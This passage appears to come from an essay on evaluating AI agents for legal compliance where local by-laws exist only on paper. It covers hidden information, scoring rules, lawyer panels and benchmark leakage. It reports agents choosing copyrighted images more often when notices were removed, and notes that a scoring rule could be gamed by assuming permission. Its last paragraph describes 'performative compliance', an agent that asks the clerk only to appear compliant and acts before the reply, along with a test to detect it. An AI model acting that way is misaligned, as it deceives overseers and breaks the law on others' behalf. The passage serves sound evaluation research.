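*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment (2026)* describes an agent that checks texts against thirteen Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international legal instruments. No accepted benchmark existed for that body of law, so the agent's developers had to decide how to evaluate it without one. Showing that an agent follows the law will be even harder in a town that keeps its laws in a paper binder.

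The easiest way to test what an agent does when it cannot find the law is to withhold information on purpose, as in the hundred-town test suggested earlier. In one version of their copyright test, Hui and colleagues removed the copyright notices from the pictures' metadata, so they knew which pictures were copyrighted but the agents couldn't find out. Many models then chose copyrighted pictures substantially more often. The agents had six tools, including ones for viewing a picture and submitting a choice, but none for asking the client about rights. A test of how agents handle missing law should let them ask somebody, because otherwise whether they comply will mostly depend on luck.

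Tests also need care in how they score missing documents. Imperial and colleagues found no terms of service for 139 of their 1,895 websites and no file for automated visitors for 77. They treated a missing document as the absence of a prohibition, so agents could scrape a site with neither document, and refusing to do so counted as an error. That is defensible for websites, whose owners can easily post their terms. If a test of town by-laws used the same scoring, an agent would get the best possible score by assuming it had permission whenever the by-laws existed only on paper.

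Where no answer key exists, local lawyers can supply one. Researchers could give one panel the agent's record of its searches, but not the binder, and ask whether a careful local practitioner would have done more. A second panel would get the binder and judge whether the action was legal. Using separate panels keeps the first from condemning a sensible search just because it turned out badly. Lawyers will disagree, so researchers should compare how often the agent agrees with them to how often they agree with each other. If two lawyers give the same answer on 80 percent of the tasks, an agent that agrees with each of them on 78 percent is doing about as well as another lawyer.

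Panels of lawyers are expensive. If three lawyers each spend half an hour on each of 200 tasks, they need 300 hours in total. For agents already in use, a cheaper check is to choose some completed tasks at random and send someone to the town hall to find out whether they were legal. If 3 of 30 were illegal, the estimated rate is 10 percent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent.

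One advantage of testing models on by-laws from a binder is that no model can have seen them in training. That advantage disappears once the researchers publish their questions, so they would need to hold back some towns' by-laws for later rounds. Lawfare lists such leaks among the main weaknesses of legal benchmarks, along with tests that go out of date.

An agent may also behave well only because it is being tested. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this "performative compliance" and proposes a benchmark to detect agents whose obedience depends on the context. When it cannot find the law, such an agent would probably email the clerk, record that it did so, and book the square before the reply arrives. Researchers can detect this by having the clerk say that the plan is legal in a random third of the runs, say that it is illegal in another third, and not reply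 in the rest. If the agent books the square equally often in all three cases, it is asking only to appear compliant.
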